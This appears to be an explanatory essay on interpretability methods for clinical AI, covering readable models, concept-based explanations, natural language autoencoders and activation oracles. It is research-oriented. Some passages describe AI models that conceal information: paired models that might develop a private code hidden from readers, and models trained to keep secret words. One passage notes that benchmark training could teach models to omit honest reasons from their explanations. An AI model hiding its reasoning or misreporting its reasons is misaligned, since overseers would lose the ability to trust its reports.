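Rudin reports that the short rules and COMPAS are about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. A judge who reads the rules can see that they don't include the seriousness of the current charge, and can weigh it separately. COMPAS doesn't include it either, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Short rules also make clerical mistakes less likely. If each entry on a 130-entry form has a 1% chance of a typing error, the chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%.

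CORELS looks for the rule list $f$ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies case } i] + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f)$$

The first term is the share of the $n$ training cases that the list gets wrong, and the size is the number of rules. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, each added rule has to lower the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is hard in general because there are so many possible lists, but CORELS finished in under a minute on the Florida data.

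Building a readable model takes human work as well as computation. Domain experts have to decide what counts as readable in their field, and analysts have to prepare meaningful variables. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand. Companies also earn less from three rules that anyone can copy than from a secret formula.

Rudin expects that accurate, readable models often exist, because a limited dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. The larger that set of models is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. This is most plausible for tables of meaningful variables, where Rudin finds little difference in accuracy between simple and complex methods. Rudin therefore tentatively suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs as well. *Interpretable Machine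 Learning* (2021), a later survey by Rudin and colleagues, restates the proposal and puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the model.

Readable models are harder to build for images. Rudin describes a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photo with parts of training photos, such as the head of a typical sparrow, and adding up the similarities. Grote thinks partly readable networks like this suit clinical medicine better than very simple models, which may not be feasible there.

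Large language models have no readable substitute. A clinic could limit the problem by using the language model only to pick out the drugs in a patient's message, then looking them up in an ordinary table of interactions. A doctor could check both steps. But the table covers only the hazards someone has entered, and the clinic presumably wanted a language model because patients write about other things too.

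### Whether a very large model can have a short explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that researchers will ever explain AI models step by step. They class these models as complex systems, like the brain and the weather, which meteorologists study without tracing individual molecules. In such systems, huge numbers of parts interact weakly, and the behaviour of the whole is hard to derive from the parts.

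They also argue that an advanced model is too large for a short explanation to capture its behaviour. Its weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte and so more than a billion times smaller. If so short a text captured the model's behaviour, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A summary can cover the common patterns, but it leaves out the odd cases that no simple rule handles, and the risks often lie in those cases.

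This argument is strong against a complete account of a model but weaker against an account of a single output, which is what a doctor at the clinic would need. A meteorologist can say that a cold front brought Tuesday's rain without being able to trace the molecules. The point about odd cases still holds, however, because each graph covers only one prompt.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite disappointing results from the field. Researchers at DeepMind spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performed one task, but the components they identified worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and DeepMind made them a lower priority in 2025. Hendrycks and Hiscott's list is uneven, though, because it includes saliency maps, which don't show internal steps,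 and omits the attribution graphs that Anthropic had published in March 2025. Writing three months after their essay, Potts (2025) argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the field's success stories are multiplying fast.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also want to keep studying models' internals. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and changes them, without working out what each part does. This might give developers better control of a model, but it would not show a doctor the steps the model took to reach an answer.

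### What clinicians ask for

In 2024, researchers in the Netherlands interviewed eight clinicians and eight experts who develop medical AI or bring it into hospitals (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*). The clinicians wanted to know which patients' data developers had used to train a model and which patients they had left out, so that they could judge whether it suited the patient in front of them. They found it hard to apply the usual summary score, the area under the curve, which measures how well a model ranks patients with a condition above those without it. Several preferred figures closer to a clinical decision, such as the number of false positives. They also asked for specific warnings about when not to use the model.

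*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, November 2026) is a second analysis of the same interviews. The clinicians cared more about how to interpret an output and act on it than about the model's inner workings. They wanted to know its limits and how much weight to give it against their own judgement. One looked for guidelines like those for drugs, which go through three phases of trials.

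Some clinicians ran small tests on the model. For an unusually fit 80-year-old, one clinician would enter an age of 70 and see how the prediction changed. This shows the doctor how the model's prediction depends on age, but the new prediction describes 70-year-olds, and nobody has shown that the patient will respond like one.

All this fits the case for testing, but the evidence is limited. Only eight of the 26 invited clinicians took part, and volunteers may be keener on AI than their colleagues. The interviewers showed them three formats for documenting a model but no heatmap, feature list or graph, so the clinicians never had the chance to reject a mechanistic explanation. Some also complained that they had too little useful information about how models worked.

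When asked, health professionals say they want explanations. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) questioned 23 of them about a tool that advises whether to admit cancer patients with Covid-19. Twenty-one thought it important to have the individual recommendation explained, and 22 wanted to know how uncertain it was. They then judged five invented cases with the tool's score alone and five with an explanation added. The explanation did not significantly change their reported trust, satisfaction or understanding. The study was small enough to have missed a modest effect, but it suggests that professionals' wish for explanations is weak evidence that explanations help them.

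### Passing a test for bad reasons

Tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, and a model can pass them for bad reasons. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* describes a pneumonia model that learned to recognise X-rays from an emergency-room device. Pneumonia was more common among those patients, so the shortcut improved the model's results on the original data, but it would be useless at a clinic without that device. In a similar case from Grote, many models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Test images from the same hospitals contain the same clues, so a model that depends on them still scores well.

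Ghassemi and colleagues can answer that this is why they call for tests on many different populations. But testers have to guess which differences matter, and Grote points out that medical datasets are often small, that privacy rules limit sharing, and that there are too many possible shortcuts to remove them all. Tests can also miss rare errors. If the clinic's triage model handles 300 randomly chosen warfarin messages without a mistake, its true error rate on such messages could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. The test would also provide very little evidence about how the model handles messages about a drug that none of the 300 patients took.

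Cinà and colleagues would combine testing with explanation, testing every model thoroughly and using explanations to discard clinically implausible models before an expensive trial. Even Rudin thinks that an explanation of the opaque pneumonia model would have exposed its shortcut. Ghassemi and colleagues do not object to developers using explanations in this way. The dispute is about whether explanations help a doctor judge a single output for a single patient. Cinà and colleagues hope that doctors will notice and report suspicious reasons, but in some trials heatmaps have failed to expose errors, and a record of the model's reliability on similar cases may be a better warning.

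Explanations can also suggest what to test. Suppose a feature list suggests that the triage model reacts to "warfarin" and "ibuprofen" separately, without combining them into a bleeding risk. A pharmacist could write a message such as "My husband takes warfarin and I take ibuprofen for my knee." A model that combines the drugs correctly should report no interaction, because neither person takes both, while a model that reacts to the words would probably warn of one. The pharmacist could run this test without reading a graph or trusting the feature labels, and would waste only a few messages if the suggestion was wrong.

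## The case for explanations built from the expert's own concepts

A pharmacist can turn an explanation into a test message only if the explanation is about something pharmacists recognise, such as a bleeding risk. In a 2025 workshop talk, *Explanations for Experts via Guarantees and Domain Knowledge*, Eric Wong asked why domain experts had "largely stayed away" after years of interpretability research. Wong's answer was that experts don't know what to do with the explanations, because their exact meaning is often unclear and they rarely match how experts think.

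The unclear meaning of an explanation and its mismatch with experts' concepts are separate problems. A dermatologist could know precisely how a heatmap was made and still have little use for it, because dermatologists reason about irregular borders rather than pixels. Wong proposes mathematical guarantees for the first problem and benchmarks of agreement with expert knowledge for the second.

Supporters of concept-based explanations therefore want experts in the field to supply the vocabulary. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers find features first and then look for medical words to describe them. In concept-based methods, experts first choose the concepts, and researchers then either look for them in a trained model or build a model around them. Clinicians have seldom tried these explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed 51 studies,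 only six of which included concept-based explanations.

### Testing a finished model for a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". Suppose a hospital wants to know whether "irregular border" matters to a model that classifies photos of skin lesions. TCAV would go as follows:

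1. A dermatologist collects photos of lesions with irregular borders, and the researchers add a set of random photos. Kim and colleagues needed only 30 photos per concept in one of their tests.
2. The researchers run both sets through the model and record the activations at one layer, $l$.
3. They train a simple linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector $v_C^l$ is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them, scaled to length 1 and pointing towards the concept photos.
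4. For each photo $x$ of the class of interest, here melanoma, they calculate how quickly the model's melanoma score would rise if the activation moved slightly in that direction:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

5. The TCAV score is the share of melanoma photos for which this number is positive.

In the formula, $f_l(x)$ is the activation, and $h_{l,k}$ is the rest of the network, which turns the activation into a score for class $k$. If a layer holds two numbers, the concept vector might be $(0.6, 0.8)$. For a photo with gradient $(2, -1)$, the sensitivity is $2 \times 0.6 - 1 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, so a more irregular border would raise the melanoma score. For a photo with gradient $(1, -2)$, the sensitivity is $0.6 - 1.6 = -1.0$, so a more irregular border would lower it. If 80 of 100 melanoma photos have positive sensitivities, the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV score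 doesn't depend on the size of the effect, so a concept that raises the melanoma score by a tiny amount on every photo gets a 1.0.

Step 3 produces a vector even if the "concept" photos are chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photos for comparison. They keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

Researchers tested TCAV on a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For the most severe grade, the concepts that doctors use scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. But for grade 1, the model was also sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and it often misgraded mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at grade 1. Familiar concepts helped her find a plausible cause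 of the error, though this was only one doctor, and TCAV gave her no way to make the change. TCAV also describes a whole class of images, so she could not have used it to learn why the model misgraded a particular patient.

Kim and colleagues also compared TCAV with saliency maps in a case where they knew roughly what the right answer was. They trained networks on photos with captions written into the image, then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on them. TCAV scores closely tracked the result. Fifty online workers saw saliency maps instead, and they correctly judged whether the photo or the caption mattered more to the network 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment shows that TCAV measured the right thing, but not whether people would have read its scores correctly,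 because no workers saw them.

### Building the concepts into the model

An expert who could change a concept inside the model would have more control than TCAV offers. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, made this possible by splitting the model in two:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

In their main example, $g$ reads a knee X-ray $x$ and predicts ten things that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second part, $f$, receives only those ten numbers and predicts the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Developers can train the parts separately or together. If they train them together, they minimise the sum of two kinds of error over the training images:

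$$\sum_i \left[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \right]$$

The first loss penalises wrong severity grades, and the second penalises concept predictions that differ from the radiologists' labels. Reducing $\lambda$ lets the concepts differ more from what radiologists mean by them if that makes the severity grades more accurate.

To see how an expert overrides a concept, suppose $f$ were a weighted sum: grade = 0.1 + 0.5 × narrowing + 0.6 × bone spurs. (Koh and colleagues used a small network, and these weights are invented.) The model rates both concepts at 2, so the predicted grade is 2.3. The radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an image artefact and sets that rating to 0. The grade drops to 1.1, and the radiologist can see which change caused the drop.

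The knee model was slightly more accurate than a standard network, with a typical error of 0.42 grades compared with 0.44. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error to about 0.3. In a second task, identifying 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour, the bottleneck models were less accurate than the standard network, getting between 20% and 24% of the birds wrong compared with 17.5%.

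Software made all of these corrections, not radiologists. It replaced the predicted concepts with the labels in the dataset, which simulates an expert who always knows which value to enter. Koh and colleagues say that showing a real benefit would take more careful human studies. When they set $\lambda$ too low on the knee task, even entering the correct concept values slightly increased the error, because the model's version of the concepts no longer matched the radiologists'.

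### Information that leaks past the concepts

A number labelled "bone spur" can carry information about other things. Suppose the model scores one X-ray 0.83 for bone spurs and another 0.87. A radiologist would read both as "probably a spur", but the small difference might reflect the patient's age or the make of the X-ray machine, and $f$ can learn to use it. Researchers call this leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that it happens when the model passes on "soft" scores like these instead of rounding them to a "hard" yes or no.

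*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the extra information about the answer $y$ that the soft scores $\hat{c}$ provide to someone who already knows the hard concepts $c$:

$$I_{\text{Leakage}} = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty, in bits. If knowing which concepts are present leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the grade, and also seeing the soft scores reduces this to 0.4 bits, then the soft scores leak 0.6 bits.

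*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that training $g$ first, before the model is trained on any task, isn't enough to prevent leakage. Soft scores carried much more information than the concepts themselves, even when the concepts had nothing to do with the task, and adding more random concepts made the leakage worse. A long list of clinical concepts could therefore support accurate predictions without the concepts mattering much, so a bottleneck model's accuracy is weak evidence that it reasons with the concepts it shows.

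*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a representation sufficient if it retains everything about a concept and minimal if it contains nothing else. Training a model to predict bone spurs encourages sufficiency but does little for minimality, which makes overrides less effective. If the joint-space score also contains information about spurs, a radiologist who sets the spur score to zero leaves some information about the supposed spur in the model. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this leakage between concepts as well as leakage about the final answer.

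Hard labels block the small differences, but they also discard the model's uncertainty, and a radiologist would want to know that a spur was doubtful. Newer designs may avoid this choice. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test for leakage in which researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. Because the shuffled labels have no connection to the images, a model that predicts only through its concepts should do no better than chance, which is 10% with ten classes. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, while an earlier one, LF-CBM, leaked strongly. The tests used small photos of everyday objects, but a hospital could ask a supplier to run the same test on a medical model.

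### Which examples, which concepts and how many

Even without leakage, someone has to choose the concepts and the images that define them. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explained one scene classifier twice, using two different collections of labelled photos. The explanation for "hockey arena" consisted of grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one collection, and plaything and road with the other. A method that labels single neurons gave very different labels to 60 of the 123 neurons compared, and it labelled one neuron "pool table" or "horse" depending on the photos.

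TCAV had the same weakness. For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated one vector from each collection and measured the cosine similarity between the two, which would be 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.078, although the vectors were good at recognising their concepts. If two dermatologists brought different photos of irregular borders, they might test the model for two different things under the same name. Kim and colleagues' repeated runs do not guard against this, because they vary only the random photos and not the concept photos. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend concept photos that resemble the model's training data.

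They also doubt that models use some of the concepts that appear in explanations of them. One explanation accounted for "bathroom" using the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. All five were harder for a simple classifier to learn than "bathroom" itself, so it seems unlikely that the model detects the toilet first and infers the room from it. Concepts were commonly harder to learn than scenes, with a median score of 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes, where 100% is perfect. The finding applies mainly to explanations of models that were never trained on the concepts. Koh and colleagues did train their networks on the bird attributes, and those networks predicted the attributes with about 3% error.

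The explanations can also be too long to read. Ramaswamy and colleagues show one that explains "bedroom" with 37 weighted concepts, including +4.2 for bed, −1.5 for coffee table and +1.3 for sky. To find out how many concepts people can handle, they recruited 125 online workers, each of whom saw ten photos. Some workers ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present in each photo. As they ticked, a program added up the weights for four possible scenes, and the workers then guessed which scene the model had predicted. Another group saw ten example photos for each scene instead of concepts.

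| Explanation | Concepts in the photo that people spotted | Median time per photo | Correct predictions of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example photos | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

With longer concept lists, people took more time and missed more of the concepts, but they predicted the model's output about equally well. They predicted only slightly better with concepts than with example photos, which took less time. For the concept groups, the last column is based on the scene with the highest total after the worker ticked concepts, so it mostly reflects how well people spotted concepts. The study had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show how much any of the explanations helped.

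When the workers could choose the length of an explanation, 82% wanted 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32, based more on these preferences than on a sudden drop in performance. Experts might cope with more. The researchers expected that knowledge of machine learning would not affect how well people spot concepts, but knowledge of the subject surely would. For example, a radiologist finds a bone spur faster than an online worker.

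### A concept model in obstetric ultrasound

Clinicians have judged a concept bottleneck model in their own field. *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans* (Bashir, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which assesses whether an ultrasound image is good enough for measuring a fetus. The model outlines the anatomy it finds, then uses the image and the outlines to rate properties such as symmetry, magnification and whether the measuring points are visible. It classifies the image using these ratings. The properties come from the international guidelines that sonographers already follow, so a sonographer can also use a low rating to see what to improve.

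The researchers trained and tested the model on 9,352 images, with scans from 17 Danish hospitals, and then tried it on 100 new video recordings. It classified 96.3% of the test images correctly, but only 57% of the head images it passed as standard were actually standard.

Two expert clinicians checked the explanations for 120 images and agreed with the concept ratings in 74.2% of cases. Forty-six clinicians from six hospitals then rated the explanations for 12 images, finding the outlines useful in 72.4% of ratings and the concept explanations useful in 75.0%. Fetal medicine specialists and sonographers found the concept explanations useful in 80% of ratings, obstetricians in 78% and trainees in only 67%, although trainees presumably have the most to learn from them. Participants also tended to find the feedback less useful when the image was poor, which is when clinicians most need to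 know what is wrong with it.

These results show that clinicians, or at least those who volunteered, can read explanations in their own terms and usually like them. Bashir and colleagues did not measure whether the explanations led to better scans. The Danish clinicians also could not change a concept they disagreed with, so the study did not test the main advantage of a bottleneck model. In another fetal ultrasound study, by Nicolson and colleagues, clinicians did better with the model's predictions, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance further.

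### Scoring explanations against experts' criteria

A language model can explain itself in medical vocabulary without any concept layer, but it may not give the reasons an expert would. Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Wong, built the *T-FIX* benchmark to measure this match, called expert alignment, on seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine.

An AI research tool searched the literature for each task and drafted a list of criteria. Ten experts then removed wrong items, added missing ones and revised the lists until they agreed. One criterion for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is that being over 65 increases the risk. To score an explanation, another language model splits it into single claims, groups them by criterion and rates how well each group matches its criterion. A claim scores 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no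 match. The explanation's score is the average over all its claims, so four claims with scores of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 give 0.625.

Havaldar and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in January 2026. The table gives the range of average scores when the researchers asked only for an answer and an explanation.

| Task | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating properties of the universe from maps of matter | 0.74 | 0.90 |
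| Classifying supernovas and similar objects | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Rating politeness | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Recognising emotions | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Finding safe areas to cut in gallbladder surgery | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Predicting cardiac arrest | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Predicting sepsis | 0.36 | 0.56 |

The medical scores were the lowest. Some of the gap may come from the scoring. Medical criteria often combine several symptoms, and the researchers had to revise their instructions more often before the medical experts agreed with the ratings. Prompts that told the models to question their own reasoning generally didn't raise the scores.

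Expert alignment had little or no correlation with accuracy on most tasks. Havaldar and colleagues take this as a sign that leading models "do not appear to rely on expert reasoning", but the benchmark cannot establish that because it scores only the text of an explanation, not what the model computed. A model might cite a patient's age and temperature because textbooks do, even if it reached its answer some other way. A panel of maths teachers would have given Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59 a high score and the true account a low one.

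The scoring rule even penalises some honest explanations. Suppose a model gives four reasons that match the sepsis criteria and adds that it also relied on which ward ordered the blood test. The extra claim matches no criterion and scores 0, so the explanation's score falls from 1.0 to 0.8. Training models to score well on such a benchmark would teach them to leave that reason out.

### Reasons that have no familiar name

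The ward is the reason a doctor would most want to know about. If explanations in familiar terms hide such reasons, they lose much of their purpose. How much they hide depends on the method.

TCAV is good for checking whether a model relies on a concept, but the expert has to suspect that concept first. The pneumonia model, for example, had learned to recognise X-rays from an emergency-room device. Radiologists using TCAV would probably test it for cloudy lung tissue, fluid and heart size. They would learn nothing about the device from the scores unless someone thought to collect images of it. Kim and colleagues detected reliance on captions because they had added the captions and tested for them. They also found that an image classifier associated aprons with women because they had tested a "female" concept.

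A strict bottleneck, by contrast, can stop a model from using the device directly. Koh and colleagues tested this by pasting each species of bird onto its own kind of background for training, then swapping the backgrounds between species for the test. A standard network got 63% of the birds wrong, while the bottleneck models got 48% to 50% wrong. The concepts helped because several species share a wing colour, so the model saw each colour against many backgrounds. Forcing the model to use familiar terms reduced its reliance on the background instead of hiding it.

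But a shortcut can also affect the concept scores. If emergency patients more often have cloudy lung tissue, $g$ can learn to raise the "cloudy tissue" score whenever it detects the device. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a model with such a shortcut can still predict its concepts accurately on a skewed test set. The radiologist would then see a high score for a legitimate clinical sign and have less reason to be suspicious than with no explanation.

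A model could pick up a real sign of disease that radiologists have not named, and a strict bottleneck would discard it. Koh and colleagues suggest adding a side channel that lets the model use the image directly as well as the concepts. But an expert who overrides "bone spur" then can't tell whether the side channel is still responding to the spur. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such side channels as a possible source of leakage, both between concepts and about the final answer. Experts might instead learn the new concept, an approach researchers have tried with chess players.

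An explanation that leaves some reasons out is less misleading if it shows how much is missing. One method that Ramaswamy and colleagues examined splits each prediction into a part explained by named concepts and an unexplained remainder. A radiologist who saw a large remainder would know that the familiar concepts explained only part of the prediction, and could ask an interpretability specialist to investigate the rest, perhaps with a sparse autoencoder, whose features nobody chose in advance. If the device contributed to the "cloudy tissue" score, the remainder would not reveal it, because its effect would count as explained. To find that effect, someone would have to compare the scores on X-rays of healthy lungs taken with and without the device.

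## The case for having an AI system put internals into plain language

A list of concepts chosen in advance can leave out a reason for a model's prediction, such as the make of the X-ray machine. If an AI system could instead describe the model's activations in ordinary language, which has no fixed list of concepts, a radiologist might read that the prediction depended on the machine's make without having suspected it, and without learning to interpret features or graphs.

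Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) announces a method for having an AI system put a model's internals into plain language. It argues that older tools, such as sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, "don't speak for themselves" because trained researchers have to interpret their output. Anyone can read text without that training. Supporters of this approach also want experts to be able to ask questions about what they read, as a doctor might phone a radiologist about a report.

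### How a natural language autoencoder works

Nobody knows in advance what an activation contains, so there are no correct descriptions from which a model could learn. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, got around this by having a second model turn each description back into an activation. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from copies of the target model, which is the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. One pass works like this:

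1. Run some text through the target model and record the activation $h$ at one token and one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. Give $h$ to the verbalizer. A fixed prompt asks for a description, and $h$ replaces the numbers that would normally encode one token of that prompt. The verbalizer writes a description $z$, made up of four or five short passages.
3. Give $z$ to the reconstructor, which outputs its own version of the activation, $\text{AR}(z)$.
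4. Measure the squared distance between the two activations.

Training tries to make the average of that distance small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2\right]}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. An NLA that always output the average would score 0, and one that rebuilt every activation exactly would score 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7.

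Plain copies of the target model produce nonsense at first, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with a "warm start". They cut texts off at random points and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to summarise what a language model must be "thinking about" at each cut. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This training usually brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Claude Opus 4.5 was given only the texts, so its summaries were guesses about the activations, and the researchers acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

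The next stage was reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. For each activation $h$, the verbalizer wrote a description $z$ and received a reward of $-\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2$, which is higher when the reconstruction is closer to the activation. Meanwhile, the reconstructor kept learning to rebuild activations from the new descriptions. The finished NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

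This reward doesn't require the text to make sense to people, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the score rose. The warm start and a penalty for drifting from the initial writing style keep the descriptions in English. To look for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests the information is in the meaning of the text.

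Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies an activation, not that it correctly explains what the activation does. Similarly, a postal address identifies a house without describing it. A later experiment gives their objection some support. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and found that reconstructions kept improving after some descriptions had become less useful. With longer training, the descriptions were less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem or to reveal the period in which a book was written.

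In the same study, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost every phrasing of the questions, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. This is evidence in favour of reading internals, because it shows that activations can contain information that a model fails to report when asked. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did even better from the text alone, so a person who wanted those answers could have asked a better model.

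### The rabbit and the mouse

A description is more useful to an expert if it describes something the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by editing a description and checking whether the model's output changed to match. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had found that, at the end of the first line, Claude 3.5 Haiku already represents "rabbit" as a possible rhyme. The NLA's description of Opus 4.6 at that point also contained repeated mentions of a rabbit.

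The researchers then did the following:

1. They rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. The difference, $\Delta$, is a direction that leads from rabbit to mouse.
3. They added that direction to the target model's activation at the line break, with a strength $\alpha$:

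$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

4. They let the model write the second line.

Suppose activations had only two numbers and $\Delta$ were $(-0.3, 0.4)$. Dividing $\Delta$ by its length, 0.5, gives $(-0.6, 0.8)$. At a strength of 0.5, the researchers would add $(-3, 4)$ to an activation of length 10.

At steering strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers also tried replacing the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it reliably produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku when the NLA read the layer where Lindsey and colleagues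 had located the planning. An NLA reads only one layer, and part of the plan may be elsewhere.

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit may have made that word more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the NLA had captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the added direction works like an extra instruction and the activation need not be a belief to affect the choice. The result is also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce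 it through Anthropic's public interface.

This kind of test could suit domain experts because they can write the edit in ordinary English. A pharmacist who read "patient takes a blood thinner" in a description of the triage model could change it to "patient takes a vitamin tablet" and check whether the urgent advice disappears. An interpretability specialist would still have to choose the layer and the steering strength, and judge whether an edit failed because the description was wrong or because the steering was too weak.

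The pharmacist would also have a lot to read. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and the patient's message about warfarin and ibuprofen is roughly 30 tokens long, so a complete readout could run to more than 10,000 words. Much of it would describe the kind of text and the words likely to come next, because the warm-start summaries were about predicting text. Some of it would be false, because NLAs invent details. Another AI system could search or summarise the descriptions, but the pharmacist would then be reading that system's account of what the NLA wrote.

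Bazzani and Mossing shortened the readout by averaging the activations over stretches of up to 256 tokens and describing each average. This helps with information present throughout a passage but dilutes information that appears at only one point, as happened with a secret word that the model represented mainly at the start of its reply. If the triage model represented the bleeding risk only at the word "ibuprofen", the description of the average might leave out the risk the pharmacist needed to know about.

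### Asking questions about an activation

A doctor with a specific concern may prefer to ask about it rather than read a general description. An activation oracle is a language model that takes in activations and answers questions about them. Barez's proposed "investigator" model, which would answer a general practitioner's questions, is the same kind of system.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles, models that answer questions about a target model's activations, for four language models. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholder symbols and a question, such as whether a review is positive. The researchers scale the target model's activations to the same length as the oracle's own activations at the placeholders, then add the two. The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about hidden instructions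 given to the target model, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predictions of the words before or after an activation.

The researchers then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, a model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word did not appear in the input text, so the oracle could not have found it just by reconstructing what the model had read. In many other tests, the oracle could have found the answer that way. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, which makes its performance hard to interpret. A doctor who asked whether the triage model had recognised a bleeding risk might instead get the oracle's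 own medical opinion of the message.

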